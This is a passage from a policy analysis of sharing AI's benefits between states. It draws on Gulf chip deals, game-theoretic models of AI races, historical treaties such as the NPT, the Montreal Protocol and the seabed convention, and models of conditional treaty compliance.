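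The deals also fit the term "benefit-sharing" only loosely. The Gulf states were paying for the chips and investing heavily in the United States, and they mostly received permission to buy the chips in return.

The exchange suggests that access to chips can change behaviour, because G42 gave up Chinese suppliers. A government could in principle ask for safety limits instead. But the UAE was already a close American security partner and might have moved away from Chinese technology anyway. G42 also gave up suppliers it could replace, while a frontier state that accepted safety limits would have to give up its own most advanced work.

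The Gulf's dependence is easier to see. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes how turmoil at Nvidia threatens the AI plans of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. American policy can also change. The Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November 2026, according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026).

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization offers

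China offers a different exchange through the World AI Cooperation Organization. The founding agreement commits the organization to joint contribution for "shared benefit", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization plans to help with skills, standards and open-source software, which could be useful to founding members such as Laos and Pakistan.

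Its published aims include safety but no specific safety restriction. Members therefore give up little by joining, and even modest benefits can make it worthwhile. So the number of signatures is almost no evidence of whether these countries would accept a limit on dangerous AI in exchange for help.

China gains a forum in which the United States has no seat. As with the Gulf deals, countries that receive the benefits are more likely to offer political support in return than to accept safety limits. The organisation could later make its help conditional on safety rules, and members that relied on the help might agree. But the rules would not restrain China unless it accepted them too.

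### Income without control

Sharing income from AI can compensate other countries for a concentration of power without removing it. Suppose one country earns 80 of every 100 units of income from AI and gives 30 of them to the rest of the world. The income is now split evenly between that country and everyone else, but the country still owns the models and data centres and decides what its AI will do. It can also stop the payments next year.

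Money gives its recipients some independence, because they can spend it on better cyber defences or a second supplier. But a safety agreement would probably forbid them to buy their own frontier AI, which they most need to restore the balance of power, so they would be accepting an income in return for staying behind.

Sharing development resources or model weights shifts more power, but it also spreads dangerous capability. Giving other countries a share in decisions largely avoids this problem because it doesn't add another developer. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could let other countries add their own tests for its models, or give them a say in how it develops and uses the most advanced ones. MacAskill's voting rule and shared keys go further by letting the other founders stop the United States from acting alone.

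Leading states are likely to resist sharing decisions because a veto could stop them from using their strongest technology, whereas payments would only take some of their income. That same limit on leading states is how sharing decisions would protect other countries. If leading states offer only money, a safety agreement may still reduce accidents, but its other members will need another form of protection against the countries that pay them.

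Sharing AI's benefits between states can also strengthen rulers against their own people. Dennis and colleagues note that advanced AI could help governments carry out intrusive surveillance. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies, so chips that make them less dependent on the great powers could also give their ruling families more control at home. Paying citizens directly would reduce this danger, but governments may object to foreigners deciding how to distribute money in their countries.

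### What happens in models of a race with a shared prize

If the winner of an AI race had to share its gains, losing would be less frightening and each side might spend more time on safety. Recent models support this idea but differ on how much sharing it would take.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* imagines two identical countries deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the value of the prize and π the chance that the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, each country suffers damage D. The country that deploys first also pays a cost I, and the loser receives a share f of the prize. The two payoffs are

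First: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: fπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it has no effect on which position a country prefers. Going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2f)π)

A planner who cared about both countries would count the damage twice and wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. When V is between these two values, the countries rush to deploy an AGI too dangerous for their combined good.

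Suppose the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, D is 100 and I is 1. The planner would wait until the prize is worth about 23. With no sharing, the countries rush once the prize exceeds 1.1. Giving the loser 20% of the prize raises that threshold only to 1.9, and giving the loser 40% raises it to 5.6. The loser must receive almost 48% before the countries wait as long as the planner would. With an equal split, neither country gains from going first, because the leader alone pays the cost of deployment.

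This result assumes that the other country is about to deploy anyway, so waiting makes no one safer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and develop it as safely as possible. If both pause, they avoid the risk. The size of the disaster therefore affects their decision, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

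A simplified version shows why. Suppose the states are equally capable, a safe win is worth 1, and the loser gets a fraction f of that. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects (1 + f) / 2. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins but has a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs it K. Pausing is better if

(1 + f) / 2 > 0.85 − 0.15K

Without sharing, a state will keep to the pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser gets 30%, that threshold falls to 1.3. If the loser gets more than 70%, a state prefers the pause even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond the lost prize. Moderate sharing therefore helps much more when restraint by both sides prevents the disaster.

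*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three companies instead of two states. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for making AI more capable. Working faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all three share. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

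| Arrangement | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies compete for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed matters half as much to who wins | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The companies in Gan's model care only about their average payoff, so they value a guaranteed third of the prize as much as a one-in-three chance of all of it. Equal sharing would therefore have the same effect as making speed irrelevant. If the companies split half of the prize equally and competed for the rest, each would gain half as much from speeding up, and the risk would fall to about 49%. Even partial sharing helps considerably in this model because a company can slow down a little instead of having to choose between deploying and waiting.

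By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not change the reward for developing AI quickly. It provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

The 75% figure comes from an illustrative scenario, and the effect of removing the reward for speed depends on it. When racing carries a 75% risk, removing the reward closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but when racing carries a 25% risk, it closes 69%. It contributes even less if the companies must first take full account of the danger they create. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, and a commercial prize is much easier to divide than military dominance.

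All these results depend on the winner sharing as promised. In the example with two countries, the loser needed almost 48% of the prize. If both countries thought the winner had only a 60% chance of keeping its promise, the promised share would have to be about 79% to have the same effect. A promise that large would give the winner a stronger reason to break it.

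## What benefit-sharing achieved in earlier treaties

The race models assume that states act differently when promised a share of the prize. Governments have tried benefit-sharing in agreements on nuclear technology, the ozone layer, pandemic influenza and deep-sea mining. Each case can be judged by what states shared, whether they could take it back, whether reluctant states accepted limits in return, and whether the sharing spread the danger.

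Two other causes can make benefit-sharing look more successful than it was. A state may join a treaty because others threaten it, or it may never have wanted what the treaty forbids. In the second case, called a selection effect, the treaty gets credit for good behaviour that would have happened without it.

### What the non-proliferation treaty offered

In return for countries giving up nuclear weapons, Article IV of the NPT recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits other members to help them develop it if they can. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programme provides some of this help by training specialists and supplying equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, pest control and power. But any member of the agency can apply, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, so the programme gives countries no reason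 to join the treaty. Trade in reactors and fuel was a stronger inducement, because a few supplier countries controlled it and could refuse to sell.

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) divides the countries without nuclear weapons into three groups. Those that gave up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Mexico and Senegal, accepted its standard terms. Others joined only after the United States or the Soviet Union added a bribe or a threat, often a promise of military protection. A few, such as India and Pakistan, would have demanded too much in return for joining, so the superpowers left them out and sometimes punished them.

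Separate bargains save money because a single offer to all states must be generous enough for the most reluctant one. The three imaginary countries in the earlier example needed benefits worth more than 1, 6 and 50 units to join an AI agreement. Offering all three the same terms would cost over 150 units, while separate offers would cost a little over 57. With a hundred more countries like the first, the same terms for all would cost over 5,150 units, and separate offers a little over 157.

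Verdier tested the theory on the dates when 151 countries ratified the NPT. At any given time, a country under a superpower's protection was 71% more likely to ratify than a similar country without it, except for Latin American countries in a defence pact with the United States. A country with a long-standing military rival was 41% less likely to ratify. A large increase in American aid made ratification only 4% more likely, but the aid data cover all economic and military aid, so this is a poor test of nuclear benefits.

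Better evidence on nuclear trade comes from 1977 to 1991, when the supplier countries stopped coordinating their export rules. Countries outside the treaty could then hope to buy what they wanted without joining, and the rate of ratification fell by half. The rate recovered after the suppliers tightened their rules again, but the end of the Cold War at about the same time may explain some of the recovery.

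### Why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified

Diplomatic records give more detail on three countries that hesitated to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, shows that the test led Canada and the United States to press other countries to ratify the treaty.

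Italy had signed the treaty but not ratified it. When the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March 1975, the Canadians said they would seriously consider supplying uranium only after Italy ratified. An American official warned that nuclear cooperation and loans for power stations might suffer too. Italy ratified in May. Its prime minister, Aldo Moro, told one of his ambassadors that the countries supplying Italy's uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

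In January 1972 President Richard Nixon privately suggested that Japan take its time over ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep China worried that Japan might build a bomb. After India's nuclear test, American officials changed course and hinted that Japan's supply of nuclear fuel would be safer inside the treaty. Japanese opponents pointed out that the United States was planning to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. This argument weakened once the United States attached stricter inspections to those sales and suppliers began tightening their export rules. Japan ratified in June 1976.

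Many scholars credit the US Congress with South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because on 7 March 1975 a senator moved to hold up a loan for a reactor, and South Korea ratified in April. O'Mahoney found that the decision came earlier. Canada had told the South Korean government in January that it would sell a reactor only to a country that had ratified, and by 26 February a Canadian diplomat had learned that President Park Chung Hee would ratify. Access to a reactor persuaded South Korea to ratify, but ratification did not immediately bring the restraint it was supposed to guarantee. South Korea's secret weapons programme continued until December 1976, when American threats and technical failures ended it.

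All three countries wanted to protect supplies or purchases they were already counting on. In terms of the joining condition, Canada and the United States lowered the value of staying out rather than raising the value of joining. But they could threaten to withhold supplies only because these countries relied on foreign nuclear technology. Sharing that technology therefore created the leverage, which worked because the suppliers could still refuse to deliver.

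Threats like these are hard to find in statistics. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements and found very little evidence that suppliers chose their partners to prevent the spread of weapons. O'Mahoney suggests that a selection effect may hide the connection, because countries that feared losing nuclear aid ratified in time. Suppliers therefore never had to carry out their threats, and the data contain no refusals.

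### Whether nuclear aid spread the bomb

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same agreements and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists raised the risk. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the atomic agency's technical cooperation programme, which earlier research had left out. Countries that received its help with the fuel cycle (the production and reprocessing of nuclear fuel) were also more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

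These correlations do not prove that the aid caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, to gain skills and disguise its purpose. Hymans (2011) even argues, from the case of Yugoslavia, that civil nuclear cooperation can seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined power stations instead of cooperation agreements. The table gives the results for 1954 to 2000. A country-year is one country observed for one year, and the number of weapons programmes in the last column is approximately the product of the two middle columns.

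| Nuclear power reactors | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 0.25% | 5,606 | 14 |
| At least one operating | 0.17% | 592 | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 | 4 |

Whether countries with nuclear power programmes look more likely to seek weapons depends on whether reactors under construction count. If they do, these countries look more than twice as likely as others to seek weapons, but that figure is based on about four cases, and one fewer would reduce their rate from 0.51% to 0.38%. Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as wealth or military rivalry. None showed a clear effect in either direction, though there were so few weapons programmes that a real effect could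 have gone undetected.

The history also counts against a simple link between nuclear power and the pursuit of weapons. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had started a power programme first.

Miller argues that nuclear power programmes make a bomb easier to build but harder to build without being caught or punished. Foreign purchases and inspections give intelligence agencies more chances to notice secret work, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Since 1978 the United States has exported nuclear technology only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those built without American help.

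Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right because they measured different things. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a reactor. They gained knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign fuel, so suppliers had less leverage over them. In AI, teaching a country's engineers to train frontier models would likewise provide knowledge without the dependence created by renting them computing power that the owner can switch off.

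### The Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium

Enrichment raises the proportion of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can enrich uranium to the low level used in reactor fuel or the high level used in bombs. The NPT does not ban enrichment under inspection, so a member can legally come close to being able to build a bomb.

In 2009 the UAE accepted a stricter limit in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, giving up enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel on its territory. In return it could import American nuclear technology and material. If it broke the promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand its exports back. People in the field call these terms the "gold standard". *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) lists them among several American proposals to stop fuel-making plants from spreading.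 A South Korean company sold the UAE four reactors that use some American technology, and they now provide about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The deal may not have changed the UAE's plans much. Its government had already renounced enrichment in a policy paper in April 2008, perhaps partly to win American cooperation. But a government can easily rewrite its own policy, and the deal turned that policy into a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it.

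The UAE also wanted protection in case a neighbour got a better deal. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States promised it terms no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries received better terms, the UAE could ask for talks on amending its own agreement.

Saudi Arabia may now be that neighbour. On 22 July 2026, the US Energy Department announced a nuclear agreement with the kingdom that could open the way to enrichment there (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back and Looking Ahead*, the two governments would study for two years whether enrichment made commercial sense, after which the US government could decide to transfer the technology. Enrichment would be limited to 5% at first, but the limit could rise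 to 20%. The United States has never given this technology to a country without nuclear weapons. The agreement should come into force in December 2026, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), though the next Congress could still obstruct it.

The UAE would then have grounds to ask for talks, although the clause does not release it from its promise. A country that accepted limits on AI might want a similar clause. Such a clause would reassure the first country to sign, but any concession to a later signatory could reopen the first country's agreement.

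### How India and China joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year had ten extra years to comply, but India and China still refused to join. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and would now profit by selling the substitutes. Both countries expected to make many more refrigerators, so the treaty might eventually have failed without them.

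In London in June 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, for instance by converting a refrigerator factory. The United States had opposed new money until shortly before the meeting. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

The London changes also rewrote Article 5(5) of the protocol, which now states that poorer countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the promised finance and transfer of technology. If a country cannot comply because the money is late, it must notify the treaty's secretariat, and the members then decide what to do. Until they decide, nobody can start proceedings against it for non-compliance. Poorer countries also hold half of the seats on the committee that runs the fund, so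 the donors cannot set the terms alone.

India and China also risked losing export markets for their refrigerators and air conditioners if they stayed out of the treaty. From 1990 members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they later banned imports of some products containing CFCs.

Two other Asian economies help to separate the effect of the threatened trade limits from the effect of the fund. Taiwan could not join the protocol because most countries do not recognise it as a state, and it received nothing from the fund. It phased out CFCs anyway, because the treaty allowed members to trade with outsiders that followed its rules. South Korea, another large exporter, joined in 1992 and did not draw on the fund. The trade limits seem to have been enough to persuade both without payment.

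India and China rejected the 1987 treaty, which already included the trade limits, and joined only after the other members had promised money. That suggests the money mattered, but the first import ban took effect only months before the London meeting, so trade pressure was growing at the same time. Most likely, it took both the money and the trade limits to get them to join.

The fund could refuse new projects but could hardly take back a converted factory. It had little need to, because the factory no longer used CFCs and changing it back would have cost money. The benefit itself reduced the danger, although some of the replacement chemicals still harmed the ozone layer, but less than CFCs did, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which members agreed to reduce in 2016.

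AI has no equally good substitute. A government seeking better medical diagnosis could accept a safe, narrow model instead of a frontier one, much as a refrigerator maker could accept a different chemical, but one seeking a military lead would consider the narrow model a poor replacement.

### What Indonesia gained by withholding virus samples

For decades countries sent influenza samples to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed them to vaccine makers. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country that provided the virus should have a claim to the vaccine.

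The limit in this case was a duty to share virus samples, which other states wanted a reluctant state to accept so that laboratories could spot a dangerous new strain early. After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the Framework, countries should share samples of influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO, typically promising to donate or sell at a low price at least a tenth of their output in a pandemic. The industry also pays about $28 million a year, which covers half the laboratory network's running costs.

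Indonesia faced no inspections or trade ban, and if anything it was the one making a threat, so the framework is good evidence that a bargain can win over a reluctant state without threatening it. Wiaterek and Snoeij want developing countries to use this kind of bargaining power over AI, but few of these countries have anything that AI companies need as badly as vaccine makers needed the virus.

Nobody yet knows whether the vaccine promises will be kept, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. During the last one, in 2009, Australia made a manufacturer supply Australians before exporting doses that the United States had ordered. A contract between WHO and a company may not stop the company's government from doing the same in another pandemic, when other countries would most need the vaccine.

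Sharing samples also carries some danger, while sharing the vaccines creates no comparable risk. In 2011 a Dutch laboratory revealed that it had altered an H5N1 virus, originally from Indonesia, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus did not escape, but each laboratory that holds such samples is another place where an accident could happen.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, extends the exchange beyond influenza. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. WHO's members must set out how this would work in an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the members have adopted the annex.

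Those negotiations centered on when the duty to share benefits would begin. Many developing countries wanted everyone who used the samples, or their genetic sequences, to accept binding terms in advance. Countries with large drug industries feared that this would slow research. Sequences are the harder problem, because a company can design a vaccine from downloaded data without handling a sample. The United States, which has the largest drug industry, left WHO in January 2026. American manufacturers could still sign contracts voluntarily, but their government would have no duty to let them export the vaccines.

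### Why the United States stayed out of the seabed treaty

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and copper lie on parts of the deep ocean floor that belong to no country. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared these minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. A company applying for a mining site would have to offer the authority a second site of equal estimated value. The authority could mine this site through its own company, the Enterprise, or reserve it for developing countries. Private miners would also have to share part of their income and sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

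President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, objecting to the compulsory sales of technology, the production limits and the lack of American influence over the authority's decisions. Most other industrial countries also stayed out. They had the money and technology to mine, so joining would have meant giving up a great deal for benefits that would mostly go to others.

A new agreement in 1994 removed the production limits and compulsory technology sales. The Enterprise would have to work on commercial terms, without the funding the original convention had promised. Groups of countries with a special interest, including major consumers and investors, could block decisions in the authority's council. The United States would have a guaranteed seat on the council if it joined. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined the convention within three years. The United States signed the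 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

Rich countries accepted international control of deep seabed mining under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea after other countries agreed to let them share less. The convention also protected shipping routes and fishing zones, which gave them other reasons to join. Metal prices had fallen and nobody expected to mine the deep seabed soon, so the remaining duties required little of them at the time.

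In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 US law, including for areas beyond any country's waters. Within days, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for a permit. In January 2026 the US government finished rules that let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining permits together. The Seabed Authority objects that only it can authorise mining beyond national waters, but the United States never accepted its authority. A company mining under a US permit owes the authority no share of its income.

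The Seabed Authority had no profits to distribute in its first three decades, because commercial mining had not begun. A promise to share AI profits that might arrive in the distant future could have the same weakness. States would find it easy to agree while the profits were uncertain, but the leading state could leave once the profits looked large.

### Comparing the four treaties

| Treaty | What states shared | Could providers withdraw it? | Did reluctant states accept limits? | Did sharing spread the danger? |
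|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Reactors, fuel and training | Fuel and future sales, yes; knowledge, no | Some, often under threat or with military protection | Knowledge probably did; the evidence on power stations is unclear |
| Ozone | Money and substitute chemicals | Future payments only | Yes, with trade limits as well as money | Hardly; it reduced the use of CFCs |
| Influenza | Virus samples in exchange for vaccines and money | Yes; governments could block vaccine exports | Indonesia accepted a duty to share samples | Samples added some risk; vaccines did not |
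| Seabed | Mining sites, income and, at first, technology | The leading state could stay out | Most rich states did, once they had to share less; the United States did not | No comparable danger |

Benefits worked best where states gave up something they could replace or did not badly need. India could make refrigerators with other chemicals, and Indonesia lost no military strength by sending a virus to a laboratory. Countries that wanted nuclear weapons for their security usually had to be offered protection or threatened as well, and some still refused. The seabed treaty had the same problem on the provider's side, because the country with the best alternative kept its freedom to act alone.

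This record supports the view that money and monitored access to AI would win over countries without frontier developers more easily than they would win over a rival to the United States. None of the four treaties took away a country's decisive military lead.

### How to measure what benefits add

The ozone treaty offers a way to separate the effect of benefits from that of threats. Developing countries just below the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person could receive money and a ten-year delay. Those just above it could not, but they faced the same trade restrictions. If countries just below the limit joined sooner than similar countries just above it, that would be evidence that the benefits worked. However, few countries were close to the limit, and the comparison could not separate the effect of the money from that of the delay.

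To test whether offers of nuclear technology brought countries into the treaty, researchers would need records of the offers countries refused as well as those they accepted. They could then compare countries with similar enemies and technical skills that received different offers. Supporters of benefit-sharing would expect better offers to bring in more countries even without threats, while critics would expect the offers to matter only to countries that had little interest in the bomb.

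Governments could run a cleaner test with AI by offering a group of countries subsidised access to advanced models in return for outside audits of their largest training runs. A lottery would decide which countries received the offer first. Comparing them with the remaining countries, before those received the offer too, would show how many accepted audits because of the benefit. The test would work only among countries with developers to audit, and neither the United States nor China would let a lottery determine its position in frontier AI.

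## Do states keep agreements only while others do?

A state that joins an agreement for its benefits may still leave if other members cheat. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what terms they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to give it up too, according to Kaplow in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*. This is an example of conditional compliance, in which a state keeps an agreement only as long as others keep it or promised benefits arrive.

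Conditional compliance can sustain an agreement without a world government, because each member knows that cheating would release the others from their promises. It can also destroy an agreement if one violation leads to another. A treaty limiting American and Chinese AI would depend heavily on conditional compliance, since no court or army could force either country to obey.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

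Suppose two states have agreed to limit AI, and each decides every year whether to comply. Each gets R a year while both comply. A state that cheats in secret gets a larger amount, T. Once the other state finds out, the agreement ends for good and each gets P a year, which is less than R.

Let q be the chance that the other side detects cheating in any given year, and d the weight a government puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects the agreement to stop mattering, has a low d. A state that always complies gets

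R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

Let V be the value of cheating until caught. The cheater gets T this year. By next year the other side has either caught it, with chance q, or missed it, which leaves the cheater where it started:

V = T + d[qP / (1 − d) + (1 − q)V]

Solving for V and comparing it with R / (1 − d) shows that compliance pays if

d × q × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)

The right side is what a cheater gains now, and the left side is what it can expect to lose later. In the examples below, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1.

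| Arrangement | Chance of detection each year | Smallest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| No shared benefits | 100% | 0.50 |
| No shared benefits | 25% | 0.80 |
| Benefit worth 1 a year, lost on detection | 25% | 0.73 |
| One payment in advance | 25% | 0.80 |

A continuing benefit encourages compliance because a state that cheats stands to lose it. To make up fully for the weaker detection and bring d back down to 0.50, the benefit would have to be worth 6 a year, twice as much as the agreement itself. A payment in advance may persuade a state to sign, but it gives the state no reason to comply afterwards, because the state keeps the money whether or not it cheats. The same is true of chips once they have arrived.

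If a government discounts the future only because the agreement might stop mattering, a discount factor (d) of 0.80 means it sees a 20% chance of that happening each year. A government that expects superintelligence soon might put the chance at 50%, and would then comply only if cheating were certain to be discovered within a year. Belief in rapid progress therefore makes a treaty more urgent but harder to sustain.

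The condition shows only that compliance can last. If each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, whatever the values of d and q.

### If cheating could win lasting dominance

The calculation assumes that the victim can always retaliate, which might be impossible against a state that had secretly built superintelligence.

Suppose the other side has a chance q of discovering a secret project in time. If it does, the agreement ends as before. If not, the cheater gets W every year from then on, and nobody can take it away. Compliance now pays only if

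R ≥ (1 − d)T + d[qP + (1 − q)W]

With W at 10, a 25% chance of detection and the other payoffs unchanged, the right side is 5 + 2.75d. That is always more than 3, so cheating is better than complying at every value of d. Patience supports compliance in the ordinary game, but here it makes cheating more attractive, because a government that cares more about the distant future also cares more about dominating it. Even the most patient government would comply only if the chance of timely detection were at least 78%, or about 98% if dominance were worth 100 a year.

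The result depends on the cheater expecting to control the AI it builds. Suppose its leaders thought the AI was as likely to escape control as to obey them, and that they would lose 10 a year if it escaped. W would then average zero, and complying would be the better choice at any d above about 0.42, even with a 25% chance of detection. Miotti's argument for a ban relies on leaders seeing superintelligence this way. The threat of retaliation deters other leaders only while the other side can still catch up.

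### Reciprocity in wartime

War is a hard test of whether states keep agreements only while others do, because the parties are already enemies and no higher authority can punish them. The political scientist James Morrow studied wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. He presented draft chapters of a book on the subject at IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar at New York University.

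Morrow scored how well each state followed the laws of war towards each enemy it fought. He scored nine subjects separately, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons, and relied mainly on the work of historians. Of the 947 cases for which he had evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none.

Enemies tended to treat each other alike. In 1,066 comparisons, the two sides had the same level of compliance 54% of the time and were within one level of each other 93% of the time. The 93% figure is less impressive than it looks because there were only four levels. If the sides had behaved independently, with levels spread roughly as in the 947 cases, they would still have matched in about a third of comparisons and been within one level in about three quarters.

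Each side responded to the other's conduct between 28% and 162% more strongly when both had ratified the relevant treaty, and full compliance was also somewhat more common. Morrow's explanation is that when both sides have accepted a treaty, each knows what to expect and what counts as a violation.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified, but that ratification did not affect how non-democracies behaved. If AI treaties work the same way, the United States could infer little from China's ratification alone. The treaty would affect China's behavior mostly because China would know how the United States would respond to a violation.

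Morrow's scores cover whole wars, so they cannot show who broke the rules first or whether the other side was retaliating. Enemies might also behave alike because a war was especially brutal for both. The pattern remained when he used a statistical method designed to separate one side's effect on the other from the reverse effect. But people who commit atrocities usually hide them, and there is little evidence on some wars.

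Compliance also depended on who was able to break the rules. States complied best with rules on chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers can use only if commanders supply them, and worst with rules on the treatment of civilians, whom any soldier can harm without orders. An enemy may mistake a soldier's crime for government policy and retaliate, after which both sides abandon restraint. An AI treaty could face the same problem. A government can control a huge data centre much as it controls chemical weapons, but it may not know what every small laboratory is doing, and a rival may not believe that it is unaware.

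The side that is winning a war can often protect itself from retaliation. Morrow therefore expected that if the first violation came late in a war, the winning side would be more likely to commit it. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, reports that the evidence supported Morrow's predictions, including this one. The winning side's protection from retaliation is a mild version of the problem of lasting dominance.

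Chilton illustrates reciprocity with Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4% of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers. Unlike Germany and the Western powers, the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaties on prisoners. But Nazi leaders considered Soviet prisoners racially inferior and deliberately let huge numbers of them starve, so the missing ratification can explain at most part of the difference.

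Morrow argues that ratification shows what a state intends. If so, Chilton argues, pressing unwilling states to ratify is a mistake, because ratifying under pressure shows very little about their intentions. But Italy and Japan ratified the NPT partly under pressure and kept their promises. Pressure may work when a treaty has inspectors who can check what reluctant members do after they ratify.

### How one state's cheating affects the rest

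In a treaty with many members, each state has to judge how many of the others are complying. Kaplow supposes that every state will cheat if compliance by the others falls below some minimum. That minimum is high for states that feel threatened or could easily build what the treaty forbids. States with no interest in building it may comply whatever the others do.

The effect of a violation depends heavily on who commits it. An agreement might have five members, where A complies regardless of the others, B complies if at least one other state does, C if at least two do, D if at least three do, and E only if all four do. If E cheats, the other four stay. If A cheats, E leaves because it needed everyone, D, C and B then leave in turn, and the agreement collapses. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably each watch the other more closely than all the remaining members combined.

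Kaplow tested the idea on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. In that period 16 other states had weapons programmes, and nine of them belonged to the treaty for at least part of the time. He measured the treaty's record as the number of members seeking weapons in a given year minus the number three years before.

Members were more likely to commit violations when the compliance record was worsening. For each additional violator in the three-year comparison, the odds that a member had a weapons programme roughly doubled. Most members had so little interest in nuclear weapons that this made little difference. But among countries that resembled past violators, the chance of seeking weapons was about 25 percentage points higher when the record was slightly worsening than when it was slightly improving.

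The link remained when Kaplow reran the analysis using only violations outside each state's own region. This test addresses two other possible explanations. A country might be reacting to a dangerous neighbour rather than to the treaty, and a state that starts a programme adds to the count of violators, which could produce a link automatically. Kaplow also found that members were about 10 points less likely than non-members to seek weapons when the record was improving, and more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening.

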